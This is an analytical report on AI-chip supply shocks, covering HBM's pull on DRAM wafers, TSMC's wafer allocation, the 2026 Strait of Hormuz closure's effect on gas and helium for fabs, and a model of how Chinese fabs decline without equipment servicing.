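HBM takes about three times as much wafer area per bit as ordinary memory (DRAM), according to Chiam and colleagues. They expect the ratio to approach four with HBM4, the generation arriving in 2026, and to rise again with the next one. Part of the extra area goes to the vertical wires that connect the stack and to the circuits that move data in and out quickly. Stacking also wastes good silicon, because one faulty layer can ruin the whole stack. Several accelerators are moving from 8 layers to 12, which makes this more likely. If each layer bonds successfully 99% of the time, about 92% of 8-layer stacks survive, compared with 89% of 12-layer stacks. Buyers are also asking for speeds that manufacturers struggle to reach reliably.

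By SemiAnalysis's figures, HBM makes up about 9% of world demand for DRAM bits in 2026. Each bit of HBM needs three to four times the wafer area of a bit of ordinary DRAM, so HBM takes 22–28% of DRAM wafers. DRAM wafer capacity is still growing, but HBM takes most of the increase, so phone and PC makers compete for a slowly growing supply of ordinary memory.

SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reported that contract prices in the first quarter of 2026 were heading for about four times their year-earlier level for phone DRAM and about five times for standard server and PC memory. TechInsights calls this the biggest memory shortage in history and expects prices to stay high for the rest of the decade (*Chip Observer*). Samsung projected a third-quarter operating profit of more than 100 trillion won, nearly nine times the year-earlier figure, largely from memory (The Standard's *TSMC's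 third-quarter revenue surges to record, beating market forecast* (2026)).

The price increases reached consumer products within months. Phone makers had ordered parts expecting to sell slightly more phones in 2026 than in 2025. By March, Chiam and colleagues saw signs that phone sales would instead fall by a low double-digit percentage, and their central forecast for consumer devices overall was a fall of 10–15%. In April, Wei described a somewhat softer market for PCs and phones, though expensive phones were still selling well (TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026)). In July he described price-sensitive products as "challenged". TSMC's phone revenue rose by 10% in the third quarter, but Apple launches new iPhones in that quarter, and phones that use TSMC's best processes are least affected by memory prices. The forecast fall in sales is therefore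 plausible but not yet confirmed.

Chiam and colleagues also calculated that a 25% fall in consumer sales would free about 27.7 billion gigabits of DRAM. That equals nearly 80% of the year's HBM demand, but the comparison overstates the help to accelerators, because each bit of HBM needs three to four times as much wafer area as a bit of consumer DRAM. The last column corrects for this by dividing by three and by four.

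| Fall in consumer device sales | DRAM released, share of world demand | Same number of bits, share of HBM demand | HBM the wafers could make, share of HBM demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3% | 32% | 8–11% |
| 25% | 7% | 80% | 20–27% |
| 50% | 14% | 160% | 40–53% |

The last column assumes that memory makers can and will want to convert ordinary DRAM lines to HBM, which takes extra equipment. Much of the freed DRAM would probably go into servers instead. Nvidia's newest server processor carries 1,536 GB of ordinary DRAM, three times as much as the previous one. SemiAnalysis expects server demand to more than offset the weakness in consumer products over two years.

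Memory makers expanded HBM production because it earned more than ordinary DRAM, but the shortage pushed margins on ordinary DRAM close to those on existing HBM contracts, and in some cases above them. The price increases from the first stage of the diversion therefore slowed the next stage. Chiam and colleagues conclude that accelerator designers would have to pay more than their contract prices to get additional HBM, probably in the contracts for 2027.

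### Who decides

If TSMC sold its wafers to the highest bidder, accelerator designers could bid a great deal. Epoch AI estimates that logic was only 13% of the component cost of an AI chip in late 2025, so doubling wafer prices would raise component costs by about 13%. But Apple could also pay more. Epoch AI puts the price of a 3 nm wafer at $20,000. At about 520 phone processors per wafer, each processor uses less than $40 of wafer, and the 520 phones would bring in about half a million dollars if each sold for $1,000. Apple and the accelerator designers would both lose far more by going without a wafer than by paying double for it. Makers of cheap phones are less able to absorb higher prices, but most cheap phones do not use these wafers. Wccftech cites an estimate that only a third of phone chips made in 2026 use 3 nm or 2 nm processes.

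TSMC does not auction its wafers. Wei told analysts in July that TSMC doesn't suddenly multiply its prices by four or five, because its customers could not survive it. In April he said "we do not pick-and-choose or play favorites among our customers". Chiam and colleagues, however, say AI customers have clear priority over consumer electronics in 2026. They say AI chips bring in more revenue and account for most of TSMC's growth, and that the AI labs' commitments let TSMC see demand several years ahead. Both accounts could be true if TSMC honours its existing orders and gives new capacity to the customers whose orders are growing. That would also fit the flat phone revenue.

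Long-term commitments decide much of the allocation before a shortage begins. Customers plan capacity with TSMC years in advance, since a new fab takes two to three years to build and another one or two to reach full output. SemiAnalysis reports that Apple's purchase obligations, the orders it has committed to pay for, grew from $8.7 billion to $71 billion. Suppliers can also ask for prepayment, which favours companies with cash. These contracts would determine who is owed wafers in a shock, but a supplier without enough for everyone may not be able to honour them all.

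TSMC also has to judge which orders are real. Creative Strategies estimates that demand for leading-edge wafers is 110–120% of TSMC's capacity, which would leave 9–17% of demand unmet. Some of that demand may be inflated, because customers who expect a shortage have reason to ask for more than they need. Wei joked that he believes every customer, but "all the truth together is not a truth". TSMC therefore checks the progress of its customers' data centres to make sure its chips will not sit in storage. A similar check during a shock would favour companies with buildings and power ready.

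Chip designs limit how quickly TSMC can shift wafers from phones and PCs to accelerators. Each design needs its own set of masks, so a wafer that has gone through the first patterning steps as a phone chip can't become an accelerator. TSMC would have to start new wafers for a design that has already passed its tests on the same version of the process. Apple's latest phone and Mac chips use the N3P version of TSMC's 3 nm process, as do Nvidia's Rubin and Amazon's Trainium3, so wafer slots are easiest to swap between these chips. Google's newest TPUs use a different version, N3E. A company without a finished 3 nm design couldn't use the freed capacity for a year or longer.

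Moving to another foundry is even slower. Wei said it takes about five years to choose a process, test it, prepare capacity and reach high output. He has an interest in making it sound hard, and a company that did the work beforehand could move faster. Tesla, for example, has prepared some of its chips for both TSMC and Samsung. A phone maker that loses its 3 nm wafers at TSMC can keep selling an older model or move its next one to 2 nm, but it can't quickly take its design to another foundry.

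Governments could also change which customers get wafers first. In the United States, the Defense Production Act of 1950 gives the president power to make companies fill defence-related orders first, though Congress has to renew that power periodically. The law has limited reach over this supply chain because most of the plants are abroad. TSMC's 3 nm fab in Arizona will not reach volume production until 2027, so before then the government would have almost no domestic 3 nm wafers to redirect. It would also have to argue that accelerators used mainly for commercial AI services count as national defence. Taiwan and South Korea have more direct influence over the plants on their territory, but they would have to weigh the interests of Apple and their own phone, PC and car industries against those of American AI companies.

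### How much a shock could draw on

AI buyers have won most of the new capacity, and high memory prices have weakened demand for cheaper devices. But there is little sign that AI buyers have pushed Apple and other large customers out of orders already placed. The easiest wafers to move are those that phone makers give up because they expect to sell fewer phones. SemiAnalysis considers cases in which 5% to 25% of phone wafers move, and treats 25% as extreme.

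Suppose a shock removes 30% of 3 nm wafers and TSMC cuts every customer by the same proportion. For every 100 wafers made before the shock, AI would get 42 instead of 60, and phones would keep 15–19. If phone makers then gave up a quarter of their remaining wafers to AI, AI would recover 4–5 wafers, and its loss would be 22–24% instead of 30%. To avoid any loss, AI would need 18 of the 28 wafers left for phones, PCs and all other products, or nearly two-thirds.

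The diverted wafers would also take months to reach the market as accelerators. They would spend many weeks in the fab, and Epoch AI estimates that accelerators go on sale about 10 weeks after TSMC finishes their logic wafers. Until then, accelerator supply would take the full 30% loss, except for what chip designers could make up from stocks of finished dies.

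## The 2026 closure of the Strait of Hormuz: a gas and helium shock to chip factories

In 2026 a war cut off part of the energy and materials that chip factories use. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February, and Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz, the only sea route out of the Persian Gulf. The strait had carried about a fifth of the world's liquefied natural gas (LNG) and about a third of the world's helium. Several analysts warned that chip production in Taiwan and South Korea could stop within weeks or months. Nine months later, traffic through the strait was still far from normal, but TSMC's revenue was at a record high.

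### What the closure cut off

Taiwan, South Korea and Japan each get 30–40% of their electricity from natural gas, according to Epoch AI's *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (2026). Nearly all of that gas comes by sea.

The closure cut the supply of helium along with gas because Qatar produces helium as a by-product of LNG (Tom's Hardware, *Ongoing Strait of Hormuz blockage will impact the semiconductor and AI industries*). Fabs use helium to cool wafers during processing and to find leaks in their equipment, and they have few substitutes for it. Taiwan was especially exposed because it bought nearly 88% of its imported rare gases, which include helium, from Qatar in 2025, up from 46% four years earlier (Hsiao, 2026, *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch*).

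Qatar's main LNG complex, Ras Laffan, has run at reduced capacity since 2 March. Iranian missiles later knocked out two of its production lines, which accounted for about 17% of the country's LNG exports. According to The National's *Qatar LNG exports hit highest level since war began despite disruption* (2026), QatarEnergy's chief executive expects repairs to take three to five years, so reopening the strait would not bring all of the supply back.

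TASS's *Qatar's LNG exports hit highest level since start of US-Iran conflict* describes a US–Iran memorandum in June to end hostilities, followed by new American strikes on 8 July. In late November the US Navy was helping about 32 ships a day through the strait, compared with average traffic of 138 a day in 2025. Attackers had hit 17 tankers since the start of that month (Khaleej Times, *Is Strait of Hormuz open today?*, 2026).

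Oil exports recovered much faster than gas exports. In September, crude shipments through the strait were at about 80% of their pre-war level, while Qatar exported 1.6 million tonnes of LNG, less than a quarter of its usual volume (The Jakarta Post, *Middle East LNG industry remains hostage of Iran war*, 2026). By November, Qatar was shipping most of its cargoes on tankers with their tracking systems switched off. The National gives a projection of 3.3 million tonnes for that month, about half the pre-war volume.

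Asian and European LNG prices nearly tripled by late September. The United States exported 123 million tonnes of LNG in 2026, about 14% more than in 2025. The increase of about 15 million tonnes was roughly what Qatar used to ship in ten weeks.

### Why Epoch AI expected chip output to hold

In April, with the strait almost shut, Epoch AI argued that the closure probably wouldn't interrupt AI chip production even if it lasted many more months. It reasoned mainly that chipmakers earn so much from each unit of energy that they can pay almost any price for it. Epoch AI cautioned that it had no expertise in war, oil or gas, and knew even less about helium.

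TSMC used 25,000 GWh of electricity in 2024, around 8% of Taiwan's consumption. This cost about NT$95 billion ($3 billion) at the average industrial price of NT$3.81 per kWh. Epoch AI puts the cost at under 3% of TSMC's 2024 revenue. On revenue of about $90 billion it was closer to 3.3%, but the difference does not affect the argument.

If e is electricity's share of revenue, m is the operating margin and the price of power rises to k times its old level, then:

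new margin = m − e × (k − 1)

The margin reaches zero when k = 1 + m ÷ e. The table uses e = 3.3% and sets m at 50% because Epoch AI puts TSMC's operating margin above 50%. The table assumes TSMC passes none of the cost on to its customers.

| Power price | Extra cost, share of revenue | Operating margin left |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 times the old price | 2.3% | 47.7% |
| 3 times | 6.6% | 43.4% |
| 10 times | 29.7% | 20.3% |
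| 16 times | 49.5% | 0.5% |

The first row matches the rise in Asian and European gas prices by April, and the second is close to the rise by September. Both rows probably overstate the effect on TSMC, because gas provides well under half of Taiwan's electricity. Power prices usually rise more slowly than gas prices, though they can rise as fast in markets where gas plants set the price.

TSMC's customers could also absorb a large increase in electricity costs. In Epoch AI's example, Nvidia sells an accelerator for $40,000, pays its suppliers $10,000 and keeps $30,000 as gross profit. If electricity is 3.3% of what the suppliers receive, it costs $330 per accelerator, and a tenfold price rise would add about $3,000. Nvidia could pay this and still keep about $27,000. The example treats the suppliers as a single company, although much of the $10,000 goes to memory makers. This makes little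 difference for SK Hynix, whose operating margin is also above 50%.

Epoch AI's analysis of helium depends on chipmakers outbidding other users. It cites an estimate that chip factories use 24% of the world's helium. Losing a third of world supply would leave 67%, or 2.8 times what chip factories need. If they were supplied first, everyone else, including hospitals with MRI scanners, laboratories and makers of optical fibre, would have to cut their use by 44%. If all users shared the loss equally, chip factories would lose a third of their helium. By the rule used earlier for wafers and packaging, chip output would not fall until 76% of the world's helium was gone, provided that chip factories were supplied first.

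Epoch AI expected the governments of Taiwan and South Korea to put chip fabs ahead of other industrial customers if they had to ration power. It added that the US government might step in to get LNG to Taiwan, because the American economy depends on Taiwanese chips. Taiwan's government had already said that a major LNG-producing country, which it did not name, had assured it of supply.

### The warnings

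Others thought a serious disruption was close. In mid-March, the headline of Tom's Hardware's *Global chip supply chain under threat as US-Iran conflict enters third week* described Taiwan's chip industry as "days away" from being crippled. The article based this mainly on the island's small gas reserve, but it also reported that Taiwan had already secured gas for March, April and half of May, so the shortage would come only if Taiwan failed to find more.

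Analysts at Barclays also pointed to Taiwan's gas reserves. Zuhair, in *Middle East Conflict Could Trigger a ‘Black Swan’ For Chips*, warned that even a small fall in TSMC's output could make Nvidia and AMD rethink their deliveries. The consultancy GlobalData was more worried about helium. It considered memory the most exposed product because Samsung and SK Hynix make about two-thirds of the world's memory chips, and noted that special cylinders, purification capacity and safety rules limit how much helium anyone can store (IT-Online's *Hormuz a tech chokepoint that heightens semiconductor, AI infrastructure risks* (2026)).

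Jochen Stanzl of the German bank Consorsbank gave the most specific forecast, saying that Taiwan and South Korea had about three months of helium and would then have to stop production (quoted in the Turkish newspaper Yeni Akit's *Baş analist, İran-ABD-İsrail savaşı küresel çip üretimini olumsuz etkiliyor diyerek anlattı!*).

Stanzl worked out how long helium stocks would last, while Epoch AI worked out how much chipmakers could pay. Their forecasts conflict only if paying more could not bring in enough new helium before the stocks ran out.

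### What happened to output, costs and stocks

TSMC reported no loss of output. In April its chief financial officer, Wendell Huang, said the company bought from several suppliers in different regions, held safety stocks and expected no near-term effect on its operations (ARY News' *TSMC says war not expected to impact material supply in 'near term'* (2026)). In June C.C. Wei blamed the company's tight supply on customer demand (Wang (2026), in *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*).

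TSMC also raised its forecast for 2026 revenue growth during the war. In April it expected growth of more than 30%, according to Daily Sabah's *TSMC net profit hits fresh record on 'extremely robust' AI demand* (2026), and by October it expected about 44%. Higher prices alone can raise revenue, so revenue is an imperfect measure of output. But TSMC also told investors in October that it was shipping more wafers, as 张 reports. TSMC could still have lost a small amount of output, because nobody outside the company knows how many wafers it would have made without the war.

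The evidence for Samsung and SK Hynix is weaker. Samsung's very high profits show little about its output, because memory prices had multiplied and a company can earn more from fewer chips. *Asian chipmakers' shift to US helium raises concentration risk* (Wang, 2026), in the Taiwanese trade paper DIGITIMES, gives better evidence. It reported at the end of July that chipmakers in Taiwan, South Korea and Japan had so far avoided broad production disruptions from the helium shock, which does not rule out smaller, local problems.

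Chipmakers probably did pay more, though none has said how much. Huang warned in April that some chemicals and gases would probably become more expensive and could reduce TSMC's margins, but he said it was too early to estimate the effect (Avcıoğlu (2026), in *TSMC no prevé que la guerra en Oriente Medio interrumpa el suministro*). TSMC's gross margin fell by 1.3 percentage points in the third quarter, to 66.4%, a drop worth about $0.6 billion. TSMC attributed the fall mainly to the start-up of its 2 nm process. Even if energy and materials had caused all of it, the amount would be small next to the quarter's operating profit of about $27 billion. However, savings elsewhere could have hidden a larger cost increase, and Taiwan's state-owned power company may have absorbed some of the higher gas price.

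No company has published its helium stocks, but Stanzl's figure gives a rough idea of how much replacement helium must have arrived. If a fab has S days of stock and a share r of its normal use keeps arriving, the stock lasts:

days = S ÷ (1 − r)

If Taiwan had started with 90 days of helium and lost only the 88% that came from Qatar, its stock would have lasted 102 days, until about 10 June. TSMC was still increasing its shipments at the end of September, 214 days after the start of March. For 90 days of stock to last that long, helium equal to at least 58% of normal use must have kept arriving. Sources outside Qatar already supplied 12%, so replacement helium must have covered at least 46%. This is a rough calculation because the stock figure is one analyst's estimate, the 88% covers all rare gases, and fabs may have recycled helium or used less of it.

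Trade data are also consistent with chipmakers being able to outbid other buyers. By mid-July the United States had become the leading source of helium and other rare gases for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan (Wang, 2026, *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan*). Epoch AI's claim about rationing remains untested because TSMC's results don't suggest that Taiwan had to cut power to its fabs.

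### A price shock and a physical cutoff

The Hormuz closure shows the difference between a price shock and a physical cutoff. In a price shock, some of the input is still for sale and can reach the factory, so the price rises until the users who value it least stop buying. Chipmakers are among the last to stop. In a physical cutoff, no extra supply can reach the factory at any price, so production continues only while stocks last, unless the factory can use less of the input or find another route.

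Whether the closure was a physical cutoff or a price shock depended on the buyer. Customers with contracts for Qatari gas lost their supply when QatarEnergy suspended deliveries. The National's *Qatar extends LNG force majeure as Hormuz disruption threatens winter supply* (2026) reports that the company extended the suspension into early December. For Taiwan's fabs the closure was mostly a price shock, because gas shipments from the United States and elsewhere could still reach the island.

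Higher bids can secure only so much replacement supply, even when shipping routes are open. American LNG terminals were already running at capacity when the war began, so higher bids from Asia could not quickly increase American exports. Much of the gas that Taiwan bought to replace Qatar's must therefore have been diverted from other importers. Replacements also have to arrive before stocks run out, and a larger loss might leave too little to divert. Because of the move to American helium, an accident or export ban in the United States would now do more damage. Governments can withdraw supply during a shortage, as China did when it temporarily banned helium exports in 2026.

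An existing data centre would keep operating even if its power bill tripled, because running an H100 uses about $1,000 of electricity a year at American prices, while renting one out at $2 an hour brings in about $17,500. Planned data centres in Europe and Asia are more vulnerable, and Epoch AI thought a 10–20% rise in total costs could be enough to stop some of them from being built. The United States could eventually host many of these projects instead, so the shock might affect where accelerators go and how soon they start running more than how many TSMC makes.

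Epoch AI's argument depends on ships reaching Taiwan. Under a blockade, the island would have about 11 days of gas in reserve, and TSMC's high margins would not help because no seller could deliver more. Equipment bans can have a similar effect on a single country's fabs, even while shipping continues, if the few companies that make the machines and spare parts are forbidden to sell to them.

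## Chinese fabs under equipment controls: how output decays without servicing and spare parts

American toolmakers stopped servicing China's most advanced chip fabs in October 2022, and four years later those fabs were still making chips. But ASML and the Japanese toolmaker Tokyo Electron kept servicing their own machines there, so no advanced fab has lost all its vendors at once. Estimating the effect of a complete loss therefore requires a model and expert opinion as well as evidence from China.

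### What a fab needs from its suppliers

Fabs try to run their machines around the clock, and the machines' makers do much of the maintenance. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* explains that ASML and Tokyo Electron station full-time staff inside customers' fabs to maintain and calibrate machines and replace parts. According to ASML's *Customer support* page, the company has about 10,000 support employees and meets more than 99% of parts requests within 24 hours from stocks near its customers. Such fast delivery gives fabs little reason to keep large stocks of their own.

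Fabs must replace some supplies at predictable intervals. The lasers in deep-ultraviolet (DUV) lithography machines, the older and more common type, wear out, and etching machines use up parts exposed to their hot, corrosive gases. Photoresist, the light-sensitive coating on each wafer, keeps for only months even in cold storage, so a fab cannot stockpile several years' supply. The lithography and etching machines also need software updates.

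A machine can lose calibration without any part breaking. *ASML's Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography and the Limits of Reverse Engineering in China* (Gilli, Gilli and colleagues, 2026) points out that small errors in alignment, temperature or vibration reduce yield. A fab that loses its vendors' engineers may therefore make fewer good chips even while all its machines are still running.

The table ranks the main tool groups by how hard they would be for a Chinese fab to keep running without their vendors. The ranking is a judgement based on how many other sources of machines, parts and engineers exist.

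| Tool group | Main vendors | Dependence on the vendor |
|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography | ASML | Highest: nobody else makes the machines |
| DUV lithography | ASML, Nikon | High, though other firms make the lasers |
| Inspection and measurement | KLA, Applied Materials | High: few Chinese alternatives |
| Etch | Lam Research, Tokyo Electron, Applied Materials | Lower: strong Chinese toolmakers |
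| Deposition (adding thin films) | Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron | Lower: strong Chinese toolmakers |

Experts disagree about the last two rows. *Protecting the Foundation* (McGuire, 2025), written testimony to the US Congress by a former official who worked on the controls, says that five American, Dutch and Japanese companies hold the whole market for advanced etch and deposition tools. ChinaTalk considers Chinese tools in both groups good enough, or nearly good enough, for advanced chips, though they may process fewer wafers per hour.

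### A model of the weakest tool group

A wafer passes through every tool group many times, so the group with the least capacity limits the whole fab. Let t be the number of months since the vendors left. For each group, let s be its spare capacity at the start, T the number of months that its parts last, and f the share of working tools that fail each month after that. Once the parts have run out, the group's capacity, as a share of what full output needs, is:

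capacity = (1 + s) × (1 − f)^(t − T)

The fab's output of good dies, compared with its old output, is then:

output = (the smallest capacity of any group, at most 1) × (yield now ÷ yield at the start)

Nobody has published failure rates for advanced tools without vendor support, so the inputs below are assumptions chosen to show how the model works.

| Tool group | Spare capacity | Parts last | Tools failing each month after that |
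|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography | 5% | 6 months | 6% |
| Etch and deposition | 15% | 9 months | 4% |
| Inspection | 20% | 12 months | 3% |

Suppose also that yield starts at 60%, falls by one percentage point a month for a year as calibration drifts, and then stays at 48%. In the last column of the next table, the fab can dismantle broken scanners (lithography machines) for parts. If one dismantled scanner has enough parts to repair two others, the fab loses one scanner for every three that fail, or 2% of its scanners a month instead of 6%.

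| Months after vendors leave | Lithography capacity | Etch and deposition capacity | Inspection capacity | Good dies | Good dies if the fab strips scanners |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 105% | 115% | 120% | 90% | 90% |
| 12 | 72% | 102% | 120% | 58% | 74% |
| 18 | 50% | 80% | 100% | 40% | 64% |
| 24 | 34% | 62% | 83% | 28% | 50% |

In month 6 the fab still processes as many wafers as before, but lower yield has cut its output of good dies by a tenth. By month 18, stripping machines for parts has kept lithography capacity at 82%, but etch and deposition capacity is down to 80% and now limits output. From then on, repairing more scanners would not increase output.

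Spare machines also change which type of equipment limits output. If the fab starts with twice as many scanners as it needs, lithography can support full output until about month 17, but etch and deposition fall short from month 12. Stripping machines for parts works best when they break in different ways. If every scanner has worn out the same part, a dismantled one can't supply a working replacement unless it stood idle and its parts are still fresh.

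### What happened at YMTC and SMIC

The October 2022 rule barred Americans from supporting advanced chipmaking in China without a licence. Bloomberg's *US Chip Suppliers Pull Back From China's Yangtze Memory After Biden Ban* reports that within days, Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research began pulling staff out of Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), China's leading maker of flash memory, the storage chips used in phones and solid-state drives. KLA and Lam withdrew dozens of technical staff, according to SupplyChainBrain's *U.S. Suppliers Halt Operations at Top Chinese Memory Chip Maker*. Mezha.Media's *American suppliers have suspended work with a major Chinese manufacturer* (2022) reports that suppliers also stopped supporting machines already in the fab and paused installing new ones. YMTC let several core employees with US citizenship resign, according to TrendForce's *If U.S. Intensifies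 Sanctions, Yangtze Memory's Efforts at Tech Catch Up* (2022).

YMTC then worked with Chinese toolmakers on replacement parts for its Lam machines, according to two unnamed people cited in the South China Morning Post's *China's top memory chip maker YMTC forges closer ties*. It also kept buying new equipment. McGuire cites a congressional investigation that found YMTC among the thirty largest customers of every major American, Dutch and Japanese toolmaker from 2022 to 2024, although that period includes nine months before the ban. These reports don't give a rate of decay because they cover staff, parts and purchases rather than the number of wafers YMTC made.

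There is better evidence for SMIC, China's largest foundry. Its subsidiary SMIC South runs the country's largest line for the 7 nm process, which is used to make Huawei's AI chips. McGuire told Congress in November 2025 that SMIC South had lost all access to American technology but had kept operating, expanded its capacity and improved its yields, with the help of Dutch and Japanese tools and maintenance. He was arguing for a ban on that help, so he had reason to stress its importance. But ASML's finance chief confirmed in July 2024 that the company still had employees in Chinese customers' fabs, according to TrendForce.

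SMIC's experience suggests that the model's failure rates are too high for a fab that loses only its American vendors. American companies dominate inspection tools, so under the assumptions above, inspection capacity would have fallen to 56% of the level needed for full output by November 2025, 37 months after the rule. But SMIC South's output grew, so its inspection tools must have lasted longer than assumed, or it obtained more of them, or parts and service kept arriving from elsewhere.

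In early 2025, an incident during annual maintenance and faults in newly installed machines made SMIC's yields fluctuate for more than a month, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's premier chipmaker SMIC faces chip yield woes*. The company expected its second-quarter revenue to fall by as much as 6%, according to Notebookcheck's *SMIC faces yield issues as U.S. sanctions limit tool servicing*. That is about $135 million, given first-quarter revenue of $2.247 billion. Both articles link the incident to the American servicing ban, because SMIC's own engineers had to do work they were not formally qualified to do. The link is plausible, but SMIC did not name the ban as the cause, and fabs with full vendor support also have maintenance accidents.

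Lack of support also seems to have slowed SMIC's expansion. SMIC reportedly owns foreign machines that sit idle because it cannot get spare parts and field service on normal terms (Tom's Hardware, *SMIC founder and AMEC CEO urge Chinese fabs*). Poor yields at SMIC don't always result from poor maintenance, however. Electronics360 reported in August 2026 that yields on SMIC's newest chips were getting worse as it moved to quadruple patterning, which uses four exposures to print a pattern too fine for one DUV exposure.

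The controls also affect foreign companies' fabs in China. TrendForce (2026) reports that in 2025 the United States revoked Samsung's and SK Hynix's standing permission to import controlled American equipment, and gave them annual licences for 2026. Two of the three HBM makers therefore need yearly US approval to supply their Chinese plants with this equipment.

### Replacement parts, engineers and machines

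Chinese fabs have responded partly by stripping machines for parts, as in the model, but the machines come from around the world. Tom's Hardware's *China is squeezing more life out of ASML's older DUV tools* describes fabs buying wafer stages (the moving tables that hold the wafer), optics and sensors on secondary markets, some of them from machines dismantled abroad. Independent engineers, including former lithography specialists, install and calibrate the parts. KrASIA's *China snaps up US chip tools via Southeast Asia* reports that European and Japanese parts can replace many American ones.

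Engineers may be easier to replace than parts. ChinaTalk notes that ASML and Tokyo Electron hire many of their field engineers in China, and these people would still be there if the companies left. The laser in a DUV scanner, by contrast, usually comes from Cymer, which ASML owns, or from Japan's Gigaphoton. The Chinese company RSLaser might replace these suppliers, but ChinaTalk acknowledges that nobody knows how well such substitutions would work across thousands of parts.

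Chinese companies have made more progress replacing whole foreign machines in etching than in lithography. AMEC, a Chinese maker of etching tools, says SMIC has bought at least 800 of its machines. In lithography, planned output of Chinese DUV scanners is five in 2026 and 20 in 2027, according to a report by The Information cited by the Russian outlet CNews. The bank UBS expects volume production of Chinese immersion scanners, the most capable DUV type, in two to five years, according to TNW's *UBS says China is unlikely to match ASML's top tool this decade*.

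For now, China's stockpile of imported scanners matters more than the new ones it builds. Tom's Hardware's *China stockpiled 343 immersion DUV tools for advanced chipmaking* reports an estimate by the Centre for Technology & Statecraft, a Washington group, that Chinese chipmakers imported 343 immersion scanners from ASML between 2012 and early 2026, more than half of them in 2024 and 2025. ASML's accounts do not confirm the number, and nobody outside China knows how many of the machines work. Fabs could move some of them from lines that make older chips to 7 nm lines, so the advanced lines may have far more spare capacity than the 5% in the example. But if 2% of the working scanners failed each month, a fleet of 343 would lose about 74 in a year, nearly four times the number that China plans to build in 2027.

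### How fast a complete servicing ban would work

The Dutch and Japanese governments restricted sales of new machines much more than servicing. In April 2024 ASML's then chief executive, Peter Wennink, said the company could still service restricted machines in China, though not with American parts, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML claims US ban on servicing China chipmaking tools will not hurt*. That September the Netherlands took over licensing for two more scanner models, which ASML can still sell to Chinese customers with a licence.

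The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the US Congress in April 2026, would close most of this gap. It names SMIC, YMTC, Huawei, the memory maker CXMT and the foundry Hua Hong. The US government would normally refuse licences for service, spare parts and technical support at all of their fabs, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*. Allies would have 150 days to adopt matching rules, after which the United States could apply its own rules to foreign machines that contain American technology. The bill had not become law by mid-October, and IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reported that the Dutch government wanted Washington to drop it. China has also adopted decrees that threaten heavy penalties for foreign companies that break contracts to comply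 with such sanctions.

No fab has been through such a ban, so predictions of its effects are opinions. The most extreme comes from unnamed experts cited by ChinaTalk, who think the machines would be inoperable within a year. McGuire thinks China probably could not keep its DUV scanners running without ASML. Analysts at Bernstein, cited in Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chip tool makers posted record 2025 revenues while margins slipped*, warned that the bill could make maintenance in Chinese fabs nearly impossible. Paul Triolo, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, expected a slower decline. He said in PC Gamer's *The US seeks not just to block China's access* that a servicing ban would "inexorably degrade" the machines while their owners fought to keep them going as long as possible. ChinaTalk itself doubts that the fabs would halt suddenly.

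In the model, the one-year prediction that lithography would fall below a tenth of its old capacity holds only if about 18% of the working scanners fail every month. This assumes 5% spare capacity and no parts in stock at the start. If stocked parts lasted six months, about a third of the working scanners would have to fail each month after that. Such rates are possible if all scanners depend on one part that nobody else can supply, but they are hard to reconcile with a fleet of more than 300 machines, an active trade in used parts and a workforce that already knows the equipment. A gradual decline, with yield falling first, seems more likely.

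### Would an EUV fab last as long?

If its suppliers left, a TSMC fab would probably decline faster than SMIC's. SMIC lost its American vendors in stages and kept the others, while a fab that China seized in a war could lose all its vendors within days. There is also almost no market in used parts for EUV machines. An ASML document quoted by Jacobs in *The Trump administration suspects an ASML chipmaking machine made it into China* lists 314 machines in use and 26 decommissioned. China alone may have more immersion DUV scanners than there are EUV machines in the world.

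An EUV light source also has little in common with the lasers that Chinese firms make for DUV scanners. McGuire explains that an EUV source produces light by firing a laser at droplets of molten tin 50,000 times per second. Gilli and colleagues argue that owning the machine does not give a firm ASML's maintenance skills or supplier relationships.

An occupier's best hope of keeping the machines running would be TSMC's own engineers, if they stayed and agreed to work. ASML trains customers' engineers at a centre in Taoyuan, Taiwan, and the occupier might also capture its local stocks of parts. With several fabs full of EUV machines, the occupier could strip some to maintain others. If the island were cut off by sea but not occupied, vendors' staff could keep working until their parts ran out, though the fabs might run short of gas or materials sooner.

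Suppose a seized fab has no spare EUV capacity, its parts last one month, and a tenth of the working machines then fail each month. It could process 59% of its usual wafers after six months and 31% after a year, not counting any loss of yield. Over the year, it would process about seven months' worth of wafers.

A remote shutdown would cut output immediately. In May 2024 Bloomberg reported, citing anonymous sources, that ASML had assured Dutch officials it could disable TSMC's EUV machines remotely. Bangkok Post's reprint of the story, *Taiwanese chip giant has invasion defence ready*, calls this a "kill switch". TNW (2024) wrote that ASML might do it through the software updates the machines need, and that the company declined to comment. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, had said that a military invasion would make its factories "non-operable", according to insideHPC's *TSMC's ASML chip machines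 can be remotely shut down* (2024). But he was describing a loss of outside support rather than a remote shutdown, explaining in a 2022 CNN interview that the fabs depend on real-time contact with Europe, Japan and the United States for materials, chemicals, spare parts, software and diagnosis.

The evidence that ASML can monitor the machines is firmer. Its 2026 document says that it can detect any interruption, abnormal behaviour or lost connection across the EUV fleet. Monitoring does not by itself let ASML shut a machine down, and an occupier could disconnect the fab from outside networks before any command arrived. Disconnection would stop a machine only if it needed regular contact with ASML to keep running, and nobody outside the company has shown that it does. Evertiq's *ASML* argues that a remote shutdown switch may not matter, because the technicians who maintain the machines would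 be unlikely to stay after an invasion. Yadav and Reason, in a report for the Bristol AI Safety Centre, consider sabotage of key equipment more credible than blowing up the fabs. Photomasks are one possible target.

It makes little difference to buyers outside China whether the machines stop at once or wear out over a year, because companies such as Nvidia and Google would probably receive none of the wafers made in the meantime. A remote shutdown would, however, deny the occupier the seven months' worth of wafers in the example.

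## Huawei after the loss of TSMC and Korean memory: a cutoff bridged by stockpiles

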